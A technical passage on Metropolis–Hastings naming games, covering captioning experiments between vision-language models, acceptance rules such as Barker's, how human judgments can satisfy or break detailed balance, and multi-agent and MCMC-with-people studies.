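With three signs, the AI can list its options and calculate the probability of each. It cannot do this for captions, because there are too many possible sentences. *Metropolis-Hastings Captioning Game* (Matsui, Yamaki and colleagues, 2025) extends the naming game to two vision-language models, neural networks that handle both images and text. The speaker's *decoder*, the component that writes text, samples a caption for an image. The listener compares this caption with its own current one, using a separate component that turns a caption into a probability distribution over image representations. The density of that distribution at the listener's own representation of the image serves as P(y | s).

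The decoder's distribution Q only approximates the posterior p(s | x) that the rest of the speaker's model implies. The exact acceptance ratio would therefore be

R = r · [p(s′ | x) · Q(s)] / [p(s | x) · Q(s′)]

Matsui and colleagues drop the second factor, which amounts to assuming that Q and p are equal. By the formula for a general Q, a long chain with fixed models would then settle on Q(s) · P(y | s). If the decoder overuses a stock phrase, the method treats that habit as evidence about the image. Matsui and colleagues also do not specify the prior over captions, so each decoder supplies one implicitly, and decoders trained differently can supply different priors.

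In their first experiment, one model had learned from COCO, a collection of photographs with human-written descriptions, and the other from CC3M, whose captions come from the web. The models learned from the captions they accepted over 30 rounds, and the researchers compared this game with a control in which the models accepted every caption. They measured CLIPScore, which uses another neural network to rate how well a caption fits an image. On images like those its partner had learned from, the CC3M model scored 0.783 in the game and 0.772 in the control, and the COCO model scored 0.735 and 0.705. On the same kind of images, BLEU, which measures overlap with the reference captions, was higher in the control, at 26.5 against 17.5 for the CC3M model. A model that accepts every caption picks up its partner's style, which raises its BLEU score.

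The harm from copying was clearer on each model's original material. The COCO model's BLEU score on COCO images fell from 31.6 to 9.6 in the control and to 20.8 in the game, so rejecting poor proposals preserved more of its original performance.

A second experiment split COCO so that each of the two models learned different object categories. Each model's score combined the accuracy and completeness of the objects it named, averaged over categories. The models scored 0.37 and 0.35 before the game, and the better of the two scored 0.455 after it. The best competing way of combining them scored 0.408, and a model trained on all of COCO scored 0.53.

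#### Different eyes and no shared language

*Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi, 2026) used agents that, unlike Matsui and colleagues' models, had not learned a language beforehand. The agents' text components started out random, and they named photographs with sequences of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100. Each agent had a fixed visual encoder, the network that turns an image into an internal representation.

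They compared how the decoder and the posterior ranked limited sets of candidate sequences. The correlation between the rankings was −0.03 at the start and about 0.77 after 40 rounds of training, when the two agreed on the best candidate 65–70% of the time. The simplified acceptance rule was therefore a poor approximation early on, when the agents were forming their first conventions. The decoder also used nucleus sampling and a temperature slightly below 1, so its proposals were mildly truncated and sharpened, as described above.

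Running only one step also makes the result less exact, because it stays too close to the listener's starting opinion. In each round, the listener writes a fresh caption for the image and makes a single decision about the speaker's proposal, instead of continuing from the caption it held before. In the running example, if the person first draws a sign from their own posterior and then judges one proposal from the AI, the probabilities are 0.36, 0.58 and 0.06, close to the correct values. If the AI listens instead, they are 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06, and A is narrowly the most probable sign.

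Even so, the acceptance step made a large difference. Ochiai and colleagues tested whether one agent's sequence could identify the right image among ten in the other agent's representation. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. They compared acceptance rules for two encoders of the same type but different sizes.

| Acceptance rule | Correct image found |
|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 62.0% |
| Score from a network trained to match images and text | 38.3% |
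| Accept everything | 15.8% |
| Accept at random, at about the same rate as the likelihood ratio | 10.0% |
| Accept nothing | 9.8% |

Agents that accepted everything agreed with each other largely because they had only three or four distinct sequences left, compared with about 91 under the likelihood ratio. The random control shows that occasional rejection is not enough by itself. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues had earlier found a similar harm with photographs of fruit, where agents that accepted every sign grouped the images less accurately (ARI 0.52 and 0.50) than agents that never communicated (0.64 and 0.65).

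Success also depended on how similar the agents' visual encoders were. It averaged 75.5% with identical encoders and 35.5% with the most dissimilar pair, whose sequences reflected one agent's visual representation more than the other's. These averages come from only three training runs per condition, and they measure how much visual information the sequences carry. Neither captioning study compares the accepted captions with an exact joint posterior, which for Ochiai and colleagues' agents would require scoring ten billion possible sequences for every image.

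## Which human acceptance rules give the right answer

If the AI samples its proposals correctly, the person's decisions only have to multiply the AI's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 by the person's own likelihoods of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The Metropolis–Hastings rule does this, and so do many other rules, including some that a person could follow without knowing any probabilities.

### The balance condition

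As derived earlier, the probability of accepting s′ while holding s, divided by the probability of accepting s while holding s′, has to equal r. Suppose the person's decision depends on nothing except r, through an acceptance rule h(r). When the two signs swap places, the likelihood ratio becomes 1/r, so the requirement is h(r) / h(1/r) = r, or

h(r) = r · h(1/r)

In the running example, B fits the elongated shape three times as well as A, so the person must accept A in place of B one third as often as they accept B in place of A.

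Tierney (1995), in *A Note on Metropolis-Hastings Kernels for General State Spaces*, proved that a condition of this form is necessary and sufficient for detailed balance. As Martino and Elvira point out, a chain with three or more states can leave every share unchanged without detailed balance, because the flows can circulate. With two signs the flows cannot circulate, since everything that leaves A arrives at B. A rule h(r) that works for every problem must work for two signs, so it must meet the condition.

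The Metropolis–Hastings rule, min(1, r), passes. If r is below 1, the left side is r and the right side is r × 1. If r is 1 or more, the left side is 1 and the right side is r × (1/r). The Barker rule, r/(1+r), which A. A. Barker introduced in 1965 in a study of plasma, also passes:

r · (1/r) / (1 + 1/r) = 1 / (1 + 1/r) = r / (1 + r)

| Proposal | r | Metropolis–Hastings | Barker |
|---|---|---|---|
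| B, to a person who holds A or C | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A or C, to a person who holds B | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| C, to a person who holds A (or the reverse) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the Barker rule, the flow from A to B is 0.375 × 0.3 × 0.75 and the flow back is 0.5625 × 0.6 × 0.25, both about 0.084. The Metropolis–Hastings flows are larger, at 0.1125, but balance at the same shares.

Infinitely many rules are valid. Agrawal, Vats and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Scaling of MCMC Beyond Metropolis*, describe a family that runs from Barker to Metropolis–Hastings. One member is (r + r²) / (1 + r + r²), which gives 0.923 for r = 3 and 0.308 for r = 1/3. They also note that a random mixture of valid rules is valid. A person can therefore switch between rules from one exchange to the next, as long as the choice does not depend on the signs on offer.

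### The cost of accepting less often

No valid rule accepts more often than Metropolis–Hastings, which accepts with probability min(1, r). Both h(r) and h(1/r) are probabilities, so neither can exceed 1, and since h(1/r) is at most 1, the condition keeps h(r) at or below r.

Metropolis–Hastings is the most efficient choice because, among the rules that give the right answer, it accepts proposals most often and so explores the alternatives faster. Peskun (1973) proved in *Optimum Monte-Carlo sampling using Markov chains* that, among chains with the same stationary distribution, a higher probability of moving between every pair of states never increases the variance of a long-run estimate.

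For estimating B's share in the example, 2.75 exchanges under the Metropolis–Hastings rule give as much information as one independent draw from the joint posterior. The Barker rule requires 4 exchanges. A session of 200 exchanges is therefore equivalent to about 73 independent draws under Metropolis–Hastings and 50 under Barker.

The loss is limited because the Barker probability is never less than half the Metropolis–Hastings one. Łatuszyński and Roberts (2011), in *CLTs and asymptotic variance of time-sampled Markov chains*, used this to show that Barker's variance is at most twice the Metropolis–Hastings variance, plus the variance of a single independent draw. In the example, that limit would be 6.5 exchanges per draw. When they simulated a standard bell curve, for which independent sampling has a variance of 1, the variance was 3.69 with Metropolis–Hastings and 5.67 with Barker.

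Peskun's ordering holds only for long runs. Tierney constructed a four-state chain in which the sum of three successive values has a variance of 15.4, compared with 14.8 for a chain that moves less often. So with few exchanges, the rule that accepts most often is not guaranteed to give the most precise estimate.

### Judging without calculating

A person doesn't need to compute r or draw random numbers. In *An Efficient Minibatch Acceptance Test for Metropolis-Hastings*, Seita, Pan and colleagues (2016) write the Barker rule as a noisy comparison: accept if log r plus a random error is above zero. The error must follow the standard logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution and has a standard deviation of about 1.8. In the example, r is 3, so log r is about 1.1, and adding the error gives a positive number three times in four, as the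 rule requires.

So a person with a vague impression of which sign fits better, who simply goes with that impression each time, could be carrying out a valid step. Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010), in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, point out that the Barker rule is identical to a long-standing model of human choice, in which people pick each of two options in proportion to its strength. (Whether people do follow it is a question for experiments, which a later section covers.)

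The error must be drawn anew for each exchange, and the shape of its distribution also matters. A normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.63 gives the right odds of switching one way over the other when r is 3, namely 3 to 1. But it gives odds of 11.7 to 1 when r is 10 and about 29 to 1 when r is 20. Seita and colleagues correct this in software by adding a second, specially designed error, which a person could hardly do.

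Another way to avoid calculation uses remembered examples. It follows the "2-coin algorithm" that Gonçalves, Łatuszyński and Roberts (2017), in *Barker's algorithm for Bayesian inference with intractable likelihoods*, describe for computer models whose probabilities are too hard to evaluate. Applied to the naming game, it would go like this:

1. Toss a coin to pick either the proposed sign or the current one.
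2. Recall a random object that goes by that sign.
3. If the object looked elongated, settle on its sign. If not, start again.

B wins against A with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, exactly as the Barker rule requires, and the choice takes 2.5 recollections on average. Gonçalves and colleagues note that no general procedure of this kind exists for the Metropolis–Hastings rule, so a person working from examples alone could follow only the Barker rule, which is less efficient.

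In an even simpler version, the person recalls one random object that goes by the proposed sign at each exchange, and accepts if it looked elongated. They then accept B with probability 0.6 and A or C with probability 0.2, whichever sign they currently hold. This rule therefore isn't a function of r, but the acceptance probabilities for a move and its reverse still have the ratio r, so detailed balance holds. It takes 5.25 exchanges per independent draw. It also depends on people recalling objects in proportion to how often they occur, which might fail if striking examples come to mind more easily.

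### Reluctance

Suppose a person accepts with half the proper probability, perhaps because changing a label takes effort. Both sides of the balance condition halve, so the long-run shares stay at 0.375, 0.5625 and 0.0625, but each independent draw takes more exchanges. If V is the number of exchanges per independent draw without reluctance and ε is the fraction of acceptances the person withholds, the number with reluctance is (V + ε) / (1 − ε), by the formula of Łatuszyński and Roberts. Here V is 2.75, so a person who accepts at half the proper rate needs 6.5 exchanges per draw, and one who accepts at a tenth of the proper rate needs 36.5.

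A person's reluctance to switch may differ between pairs of signs. Martino and Elvira show that any factor works if it is the same in both directions, so a person may switch less readily between A and B than between A and C.

An acceptance rule gives the wrong answer when the person is reluctant in only one direction. If they dislike the word for A and accept it half as often as they should, whichever sign they hold, the dislike acts as a lower prior for A, and the result is 0.231, 0.692 and 0.077. If they instead accept every proposal that fits at least as well as their current sign, but accept worse-fitting ones half as often as they should, the result is 0.24, 0.72 and 0.04. This puts B well above its correct share, even though the rule seems merely careful.

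A tendency to accept regardless of the proposal also breaks the condition. Okumura and colleagues (2023) fitted human decisions with the acceptance probability a × min(1, r) + b, which is valid only if b, the baseline tendency to accept, is zero. A later section covers how far the measured values move the result.

### Too much or too little weight on the evidence

People may choose more sharply or more loosely than the Barker rule. The usual model adds an exponent β:

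h(r) = r^β / (1 + r^β)

A β of 2 halves the error in the noisy comparison, and a β of 0.5 doubles it. The ratio h(r) / h(1/r) is now r^β instead of r, so the long-run share of each sign is proportional to q(s) · P(y | s)^β. This raises the person's evidence to the power β and leaves the AI's unchanged.

With β = 2, the result is 0.176, 0.794 and 0.029. This is the same distribution as when the AI tailored its proposals to the person's view, because in both cases the shape counts twice. With β = 0.5, the result is 0.492, 0.426 and 0.082. A is the most probable sign when β is below about 0.63.

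Sanborn and colleagues found the same exponent fairly harmless for mapping one person's idea of a category. Their computer proposed alternatives symmetrically, without evidence of its own, so the exponent applied to the whole target distribution. It exaggerated or flattened the differences between options but kept their order. In the naming game, the exponent applies to only one party's evidence, so the order may not be preserved.

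#### Always taking the better sign

As β grows, the person comes closer to always keeping whichever sign fits best. In the limit, the person in the example moves to B the first time the AI proposes it and never leaves. The balance condition rules this out, because it requires someone who never accepts a sign that fits three times worse to also never accept one that fits three times better.

B is the most probable sign given both percepts, but the policy would end at B whatever colour the AI saw, as long as the AI sometimes proposed B. If the AI's posterior were 0.9 for A and 0.05 each for B and C, for example, the joint posterior for A would be 0.82, but the person would still settle on B after about 20 exchanges.

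Rewarding accuracy could encourage people to always choose the more probable option. Sanborn and colleagues point out that this is the best policy if a correct choice earns more than an incorrect one. A person paid for each correct judgment has a reason to stop accepting signs that fit less well, but the sampler depends on those acceptances.

#### Accepting everything

At the opposite extreme, β is zero and the person accepts half of all proposals at random, regardless of fit. The long-run shares are then the AI's own 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A person who accepts every proposal gets the same shares faster. Their approval adds no information about the shape, even though the record would show a human agreeing with each label.

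### Reasoning that counts evidence twice

The deviations so far look like carelessness, stubbornness or excessive firmness. Two others look like good judgment.

#### Using the full posterior

Comparing posteriors counts the prior twice, as an earlier section explained, but people do it naturally. Suppose A has a prior of 0.5 and B and C have 0.25 each. A sensible person who sees an elongated shape would remember that A is the most common sign and compare 0.5 × 0.2 for A with 0.25 × 0.6 for B. They would then switch from B to A two times in three, whereas the likelihood ratio gives one time in three.

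The wording of the question could affect whether the person's answer includes the prior. "What do you think this is?" invites the person to include it. So does "Which of these two names would more often go with a shape like this?", because common signs go with more shapes of every kind. To ask for the likelihood instead, the question should be "Is a shape like this more common among things called A or among things called B?"

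#### Treating the proposal as testimony

A thoughtful person may also reason that the AI can see something they can't, so its proposal of A is evidence for A. This is correct as a belief about the object. Suppose the AI's only other possible percept is "not reddish". The AI would then propose A with probability 0.44 if the object is an A, 0.32 if a B and 0.24 if a C. A person who knows how the AI works and hears it propose A once should revise their probabilities for A, B and C from 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.268, 0.585 and 0.146.

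But the acceptance step must use only the person's own evidence. Over many exchanges, the person could learn that the AI proposes A, B and C in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and weight the signs by those proportions when judging them. They would then accept A in place of B with probability (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.6), or two in three. The colour would count twice, as it did when a lamp misled both parties, and the result would again be 0.5625, 0.422 and 0.016.

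A person can make this error without knowing any frequencies, by favoring whatever the AI proposes because they think it is usually right. If they double the ratio and accept with probability min(1, 2r), the shares become 0.522, 0.391 and 0.087. If they triple it, they accept every proposal in this example.

Updating on every proposal as if it were new evidence is worse still. The person would typically be 99% sure of A after about 40 proposals, even though all 40 came from the AI's single percept of the object. A Bayesian who had worked out from the proposals what the AI saw would have no reason to continue the game. So carrying out a correct sampling step means ignoring useful advice in any single exchange, which someone who takes advice sensibly would not do.

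In *Human collective intelligence as distributed Bayesian inference*, Krafft, Zheng and colleagues (2016) found a similar division of labour among financial traders. They analysed a year of activity by 57,455 users of eToro, a platform where people can automatically copy each other's trades. In their model, a user picks a trader to consider with a probability proportional to that trader's popularity, then decides whether to copy the trader based only on recent performance. Popularity acts as a prior and enters only once, in the choice of which trader to consider.

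This model matched the pattern of copying better than five alternatives. Krafft and colleagues also tried raising popularity to different powers, and a power of one fitted best. In their simulations, even small departures from one made group outcomes much worse. A user who considered popular traders more often and then also counted their popularity in their favor would be using a power of two, which is another form of the testimony error.

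The evidence is indirect, however, because the data record who copied whom but not whom users considered and rejected. The two separate steps are inferred from the totals. In a second year of data, a model in which users relied on popularity alone came closer to matching the main model's predictions. The popularity figures were also public, whereas a person in the naming game hears one proposal at a time, from a partner who may seem to be recommending it.

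### Order and fatigue

All of these calculations assume that the person applies the same standard throughout, but some changes are harmless. If the person tires and accepts every kind of proposal less often by the same factor, each exchange still preserves the joint posterior, and the session just takes longer.

The result is different if tiredness makes people less discriminating. Someone who follows the Metropolis–Hastings rule for 100 exchanges and then accepts everything for another 100 would record A about 49% of the time and B about 43%.

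Politeness can cause a similar error. Suppose the person judges correctly but, after rejecting a proposal, always accepts the next one so as not to seem stubborn. The shares become 0.48, 0.44 and 0.08. Each rejection now guarantees that the AI's next proposal is accepted, and because the person rejects proposals only while holding B, these guaranteed acceptances lower B's share.

### Rules compared

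The correct result is 0.375, 0.5625 and 0.0625, except in the row with unequal priors, where it is 0.545, 0.409 and 0.045.

| How the person decides | Balance condition | Long-run shares of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings rule | Met | 0.375, 0.5625, 0.0625 |
| Barker rule | Met | 0.375, 0.5625, 0.0625 |
| Half the Metropolis–Hastings probability | Met | 0.375, 0.5625, 0.0625 |
| Halves it only for signs that fit worse | Not met | 0.24, 0.72, 0.04 |
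| Logistic choice, β = 2 | Not met | 0.176, 0.794, 0.029 |
| Logistic choice, β = 0.5 | Not met | 0.492, 0.426, 0.082 |
| Always takes the better sign | Not met | 0, 1, 0 |
| Accepts everything | Not met | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Compares full posteriors, priors 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Not met | 0.706, 0.265, 0.029 |
| Treats the proposal as testimony | Not met | 0.5625, 0.422, 0.016 |
| Accepts whatever follows a rejection | Not met | 0.48, 0.44, 0.08 |

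### Checklist for a human judgment

For the exchange to sample from the joint posterior, the person's decisions have to satisfy the following:

- **Matching odds.** For any two signs, the probability of switching one way divided by the probability of switching back equals the ratio of the person's likelihoods.
- **Own evidence only.** The person leaves out how common each sign is, what the AI probably saw and how reliable it seems.
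- **No favourites among the signs.** Any reluctance to switch between two signs is equally strong in both directions.
- **A way out of every sign.** The person has some chance of leaving each sign, including the one that fits best, and some chance of reaching every sign that the joint evidence allows. "Very unlikely" must not turn into "never".
- **No memory of earlier verdicts.** A run of rejections does not make the next acceptance more likely, and neither does a run of acceptances.
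- **A stable standard.** Fatigue may slow the person down, but it must not change the odds.

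## When both sides learn, and when more than two take part

The calculations so far kept each party's percepts fixed, along with the likelihoods that link percepts to signs. In the complete game, both can change. An agent may start without knowing what "A" means and learn it from the objects labeled "A". The label can then affect how the agent interprets a blurred image.

### The full game

Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues wrote the game for two artificial agents, but it is easier to follow with the AI and an idealised, perfectly Bayesian person in the two roles:

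1. For every object in a collection, the AI proposes a sign and the person accepts or rejects it, as before.
2. The person draws new *parameters*, the numbers that determine which percepts go with each sign and which raw observations go with each percept. The draw is from their posterior given the person's stored signs, percepts and observations.
3. The person draws a new percept for each object, given the raw observation, the stored sign and the new parameters.
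4. They swap roles, and the AI listens, learns and perceives in the same way.

Their theorem states that this procedure is a Metropolis–Hastings sampler of

P(s, x, y, θ | u, v)

Here s stands for the signs and x and y for the percepts of all the objects, θ for both parties' parameters, and u and v for the raw observations. If the theorem holds, the parties jointly infer the labels, the percepts and the meanings of the labels.

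Steps 2 and 3 are *Gibbs* steps, which redraw one unknown from its exact distribution given all the others. Such a step preserves the target distribution, meaning that if all the unknowns together follow the target before the step, they still follow it afterwards. Step 1, the accept-or-reject step derived earlier, also preserves the target. Since each step preserves the target, the whole sequence does too.

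In their experiments, the percepts come from a neural network, which rules out exact draws in steps 2 and 3. The researchers instead alternate between training the network and updating the categories, so the theorem covers an idealised version of the procedure they ran.

### One sign in the proof, two in the game

The proof assumes one sign per object, but the algorithm stores two, and each party learns from its own copy. This is harmless while percepts and parameters are fixed, because the target distribution for each copy is then the joint posterior. Once the parties start learning, the Gibbs steps are valid only if both parties' percepts and parameters depend on the same sign. But the AI redraws its percept to fit its own copy, while the person accepted theirs when the AI had an earlier percept.

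The two-sign example from the introduction shows the effect. Suppose the person's percept stays "elongated", but the AI's image is blurred, and this image is four times as probable if the AI's percept is "reddish" as if it is "not reddish". In each round, both parties listen once, and then the AI redraws its percept. Allowing for the blur, the joint posterior is 0.259 for A and 0.741 for B. In the long run, the AI's stored sign is A or B with exactly these frequencies, but the person's is B 78% of the time.

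The error shrinks if the person hears more proposals before the AI redraws its percept, because the stored sign has time to catch up. With five proposals per round, B's share is 0.746. If both parties learn from a single record of the current sign, the error disappears and the proof applies as written. An AI that always proposes can keep this record if it sees the person's verdicts, because from the first acceptance on, they show which sign the person holds.

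Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa likewise state that the guarantee for a single update does not show that the full learning schedule preserves the joint posterior. Their simulations do not show this either.

### Does free energy ever rise?

Okumura and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that, on average, the exchange never moves the pair's beliefs further from the joint posterior. They measure this with *collective free energy*, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of those beliefs from the joint posterior, plus a term that depends only on the observations. They argue that its expected value never rises, because the exchange satisfies detailed balance.

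This part of the argument is correct. It relies on the *data processing inequality*, by which the divergence between two distributions cannot grow when both go through the same random step. An exchange leaves the joint posterior unchanged, so the distribution of the listener's stored sign cannot move farther from it.

However, Okumura and colleagues define the pair's beliefs as the *product* of the AI's beliefs and the person's, rescaled to sum to one, and the inequality does not apply to this product. In the three-sign example, suppose each party starts by drawing a label from its own posterior, and take its belief to be the distribution of its stored sign. The divergences from the joint posterior, in nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), are then:

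| | Person's stored sign | AI's stored sign | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any exchange | 0.146 | 0.140 | 0 |
| After each has listened once | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.039 |
| In the long run | 0 | 0 | 0.057 |

The product is exactly right at the start, when one party's belief contains only the colour and the other's only the shape. Later, each stored sign reflects both colour and shape, so multiplying the signs counts all the evidence twice, and the product gets worse even as each party's own sign improves.

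If "belief" instead means what each party concludes from its own percept alone, then in this example the product is correct throughout, and the free energy stays constant whatever the parties accept.

Okumura and colleagues also treat the inequality as equivalent to convergence, which is a stronger property. Two parties who rejected every proposal would satisfy the inequality for their stored signs without making progress. If the parties relearn their parameters between exchanges, the posterior over signs also changes, so successive divergences are measured from different targets. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa are more careful and do not assume that each update in their image study lowers the free-energy score they report.

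### Simulations with two agents

If the agents learn the meanings from scratch, the names are arbitrary. Swapping A and B throughout both agents' memories makes no real difference, so a chain that ran long enough would use every name equally often for every object. The researchers therefore score how well the agents group the objects, using the adjusted Rand index (ARI), and separately score how much the agents agree on names.

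There are four main experiments. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues ran two, one with the handwritten digits described in the introduction and one with 2,350 photographs of ten kinds of fruit and vegetable, which one agent saw rotated by 25 degrees. They ran each condition ten times. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa ran the other two, one with 256 simulated objects represented as points in space, in 16 independent runs, and one with images of ten scanned objects rendered from two camera angles, in ten runs. In the table, pairs of numbers refer to the two agents, and the other ARI scores are averages.

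| Measure | Naming game | Central sampler | Always accept | No communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI, digits | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.65, 0.68 |
| ARI, fruit | 0.76, 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.64, 0.65 |
| ARI, points | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ARI, scanned objects | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Agreement on signs, digits (kappa) | 0.91 | – | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Agreement on signs, fruit (kappa) | 0.92 | – | 0.58 | −0.08 |
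| Agreement on signs, points (kappa) | 0.97 | – | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Agreement on signs, scanned objects (share matching) | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

In all four, the game grouped the objects about as well as a sampler with access to both agents' percepts. Agents that accepted everything did much worse, and with fruit and points they did worse than agents that never communicated.

Agents who accept every sign from each other agree less often than agents who sometimes reject one. The three-sign example suggests why. If both parties accept everything, the person's stored sign is drawn from the AI's posterior and the AI's is drawn from the person's. Neither sign combines the two posteriors, and the signs match 32% of the time, compared with 46% under the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Learning makes this worse, because each agent fits its categories to signs from a partner whose own categories may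 still be poor.

Revising percepts also helped. The digit scores in the game fell from 0.78 to 0.71 and 0.72 when the image networks did not learn from the signs. In agents that never communicated, the networks learned from the agent's own categories instead. Without that feedback, these agents scored 0.60 and 0.64, so some of the benefit arises within a single agent.

The two newer experiments isolate different difficulties. For the simulated points, each agent first grouped the objects on its own and named its groups at random, so the agents had to discover which of their names corresponded. For the scanned objects, the researchers trained each agent's image network beforehand and then froze it. The agents could learn what the signs meant but not change what they perceived, and the game still worked.

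The evidence that the game matches the central sampler has limits. With the scanned objects, the central sampler reached significantly higher agreement on signs than the game did. ARI did not differ significantly, but ten runs are too few to show that the two are equivalent. With the simulated points, the researchers extended the runs from 30 to 1,000 updates per agent after inspecting how the agents learned, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. The scores for the scanned objects come from the views the agents trained on, not from new objects.

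More importantly for the theorem, these scores measure the quality of the groupings and the agreement, but none measures how closely the sign frequencies match the joint posterior. Agents could group objects well and still use signs for ambiguous objects in the wrong proportions. Inukai and colleagues did make this comparison, in a game with four agents.

### More than two parties

Suppose a third observer touches the object in the three-sign example and finds that it is rough. The likelihoods of this observation under A, B and C are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The joint posterior of all three parties is then 0.545, 0.409 and 0.045, so A is now the most probable.

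#### Passing the sign along

The *recursive* game of Inukai and colleagues builds on the two-party game. After many exchanges, the person's stored sign is a sample from the posterior given both the colour and the shape. The third observer can treat this sign as a proposal and judge it by the roughness alone. The earlier derivation applies, with the AI and the person together as the speaker. The resulting sign can then serve as a proposal to a fourth party, and so on.

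The guarantee holds only as T, the number of repetitions at each level, goes to infinity. The number of exchanges per object grows as T to the power N − 1 for N parties, because every proposal to the last party requires T proposals to the one before, each of which requires T more. With ten parties and T = 10, a single object would take a billion exchanges. Inukai and colleagues therefore also tested T = 1, where each party makes one decision and passes its sign on.

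In the example, this shortcut gives the third observer long-run shares of 0.493, 0.466 and 0.041. A's lead over B shrinks because successive signs from the person resemble each other, while the acceptance rule assumes fresh draws. If the person considers five proposals before passing a sign on, A's share is 0.543, which is almost correct.

These figures assume that the last listener's sign goes up the chain, as the proof requires. The published pseudocode instead passes on the stored sign of a randomly chosen member of the group. Only the last listener has weighed its sign against a proposal that reflects the others' evidence, so even unlimited repetition would not make the pseudocode match the proof.

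Their simulation used artificial data with five groups of objects, and each of the four agents could not tell one pair of neighbouring groups apart. The researchers ran every version five times. ARI was between 0.88 and 0.92 with the full recursive game, between 0.91 and 0.94 with T = 1, and between 0.60 and 0.67 without communication. When the agents accepted everything, it was about 0.01. The sign frequencies overlapped with those of a central sampler by 96% in the full game and by at least 90% with T = 1. This is the most direct evidence that a game with learning comes close to the right distribution, though the problem was an easy one with well-separated groups.

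When each agent saw photographs of household objects from a different quarter-turn, the overlap was only 76%. The full game's ARI was about 0.6, compared with 0.50 to 0.55 without communication. Agents that accepted everything agreed perfectly on the signs but grouped the objects worst, with an ARI of 0.47.

#### Talking in pairs

Letting the parties meet in random pairs takes much less work, but it changes the result even if nobody learns. Suppose the person hears the AI half the time and the third observer half the time. The proposals they receive then follow the average of the two speakers' posteriors, which is 0.55, 0.275 and 0.175. The formula for a general proposal distribution gives the person long-run shares of 0.355, 0.532 and 0.113. The combined evidence of all three parties favours A, but the person still favours B, because pairwise exchange averages the other two parties' evidence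 where Bayes' rule would multiply it. The AI and the third observer would favour A, with shares of 0.58 and 0.57, so the three parties would not settle on the same distribution.

Learning can reduce this problem. A sign that an agent accepts from one partner may change its categories and percepts, and so affect what it later proposes to another. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa tested random pairs in populations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 agents, with 16 runs for each size. In 63 of the 64 runs, agents that talked had a higher ARI than agents that did not, and their average was similar to a central sampler's. Every agent began with the same labels for the objects, taken from one agent's grouping, so the test shows that a population can improve a shared vocabulary but not that it can create one. Larger populations did not consistently do better. The researchers also state that pairwise exchange does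 not necessarily sample the joint posterior of more than two agents.

Inukai and colleagues tried a similar shortcut, in which only two of the four agents, chosen at random, took part in each round. On the artificial data, ARI fell to between 0.71 and 0.81, which was still better than with no communication.

#### Requiring everyone to accept

A group can also keep one shared sign and change it only if every listener accepts. Hashimoto and Taniguchi (2026), in *Atom as an Agent*, use a version of this rule in a simulated magnet, a grid of 1,024 sites that each have a spin pointing up or down. The shared sign is a single number. One site proposes a value that fits its own spin, and the number changes only if its four nearest neighbours each accept the proposal under the Metropolis–Hastings rule.

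Unanimity is a valid way to combine evidence if everyone takes part. When the listeners decide independently, the probability that all of them accept is the product of their individual probabilities of accepting. The ratio of the acceptance probability for a move to that for its reverse is therefore the product of the listeners' likelihood ratios, as detailed balance requires. In the example, the AI proposes B with probability 0.3, and the third observer accepts it in place of A half the time, which gives 0.15. The AI proposes A with probability 0.6, and the person accepts it in place of B one time in three, which gives 0.2. At the correct shares of 0.545 for A and 0.409 for B, the flows balance, since 0.545 × 0.15 and 0.409 × 0.2 are both about 0.082.

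The magnet differs from this because each update uses only four neighbours. Hashimoto and Taniguchi note that if every site had the same likelihood L, the stationary distribution would be proportional to the prior times L⁵, whereas combining the evidence from all the sites would require L¹⁰²⁴. The shared number would therefore be far more uncertain than it should be.

Even so, the sites learned the right pattern. They began with random associations between the shared number and their spins, and by the end of all nine runs their associations were almost identical, as they should be in a magnet whose spins tend to align. Sites can therefore learn well even when the sampler's probabilities are badly wrong, so high ARI scores are not proof of correct sampling.

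If people had to accept proposals unanimously, the share that succeeded would fall quickly as the group grew. If ten listeners each accepted a proposal half the time, independently of one another, about one proposal in a thousand would succeed.

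## Psychology experiments that use people's choices as sampling steps

Psychologists were using people as the acceptance step of a sampler more than a decade before the first naming-game experiments. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (Sanborn and Griffiths, 2007) used this method to study people's ideas of categories, such as the range of shapes someone would call a giraffe. A computer proposes changes to a picture, a person accepts or rejects them, and the resulting sequence of pictures maps out the person's idea of the category. The method works only if people choose as a sampler requires, so the experiments that validated it are evidence on whether human judgments can meet the balance condition.

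### Why choosing in proportion to fit gives the Barker rule

On each trial, the person sees the current picture and an altered version, and picks the one that fits the category. The chosen picture becomes the current one for the next trial. The category name stays fixed while the picture changes, the reverse of the naming game. The alterations are symmetric, meaning that the computer is as likely to propose the second picture from the first as the first from the second.

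Write p(x | c) for the probability of picture x within the person's category c. Suppose the person knows that one of two pictures, x₁ and x₂, comes from the category and the other from elsewhere, and has no reason in advance to favour either. If g(x) is the probability of a picture from elsewhere, Bayes' rule gives

P(x₁ is the member) = p(x₁ | c) · g(x₂) / [p(x₁ | c) · g(x₂) + p(x₂ | c) · g(x₁)]

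When the two pictures are similar, g is about the same for both and cancels, leaving r/(1+r), where r = p(x₁ | c) / p(x₂ | c).

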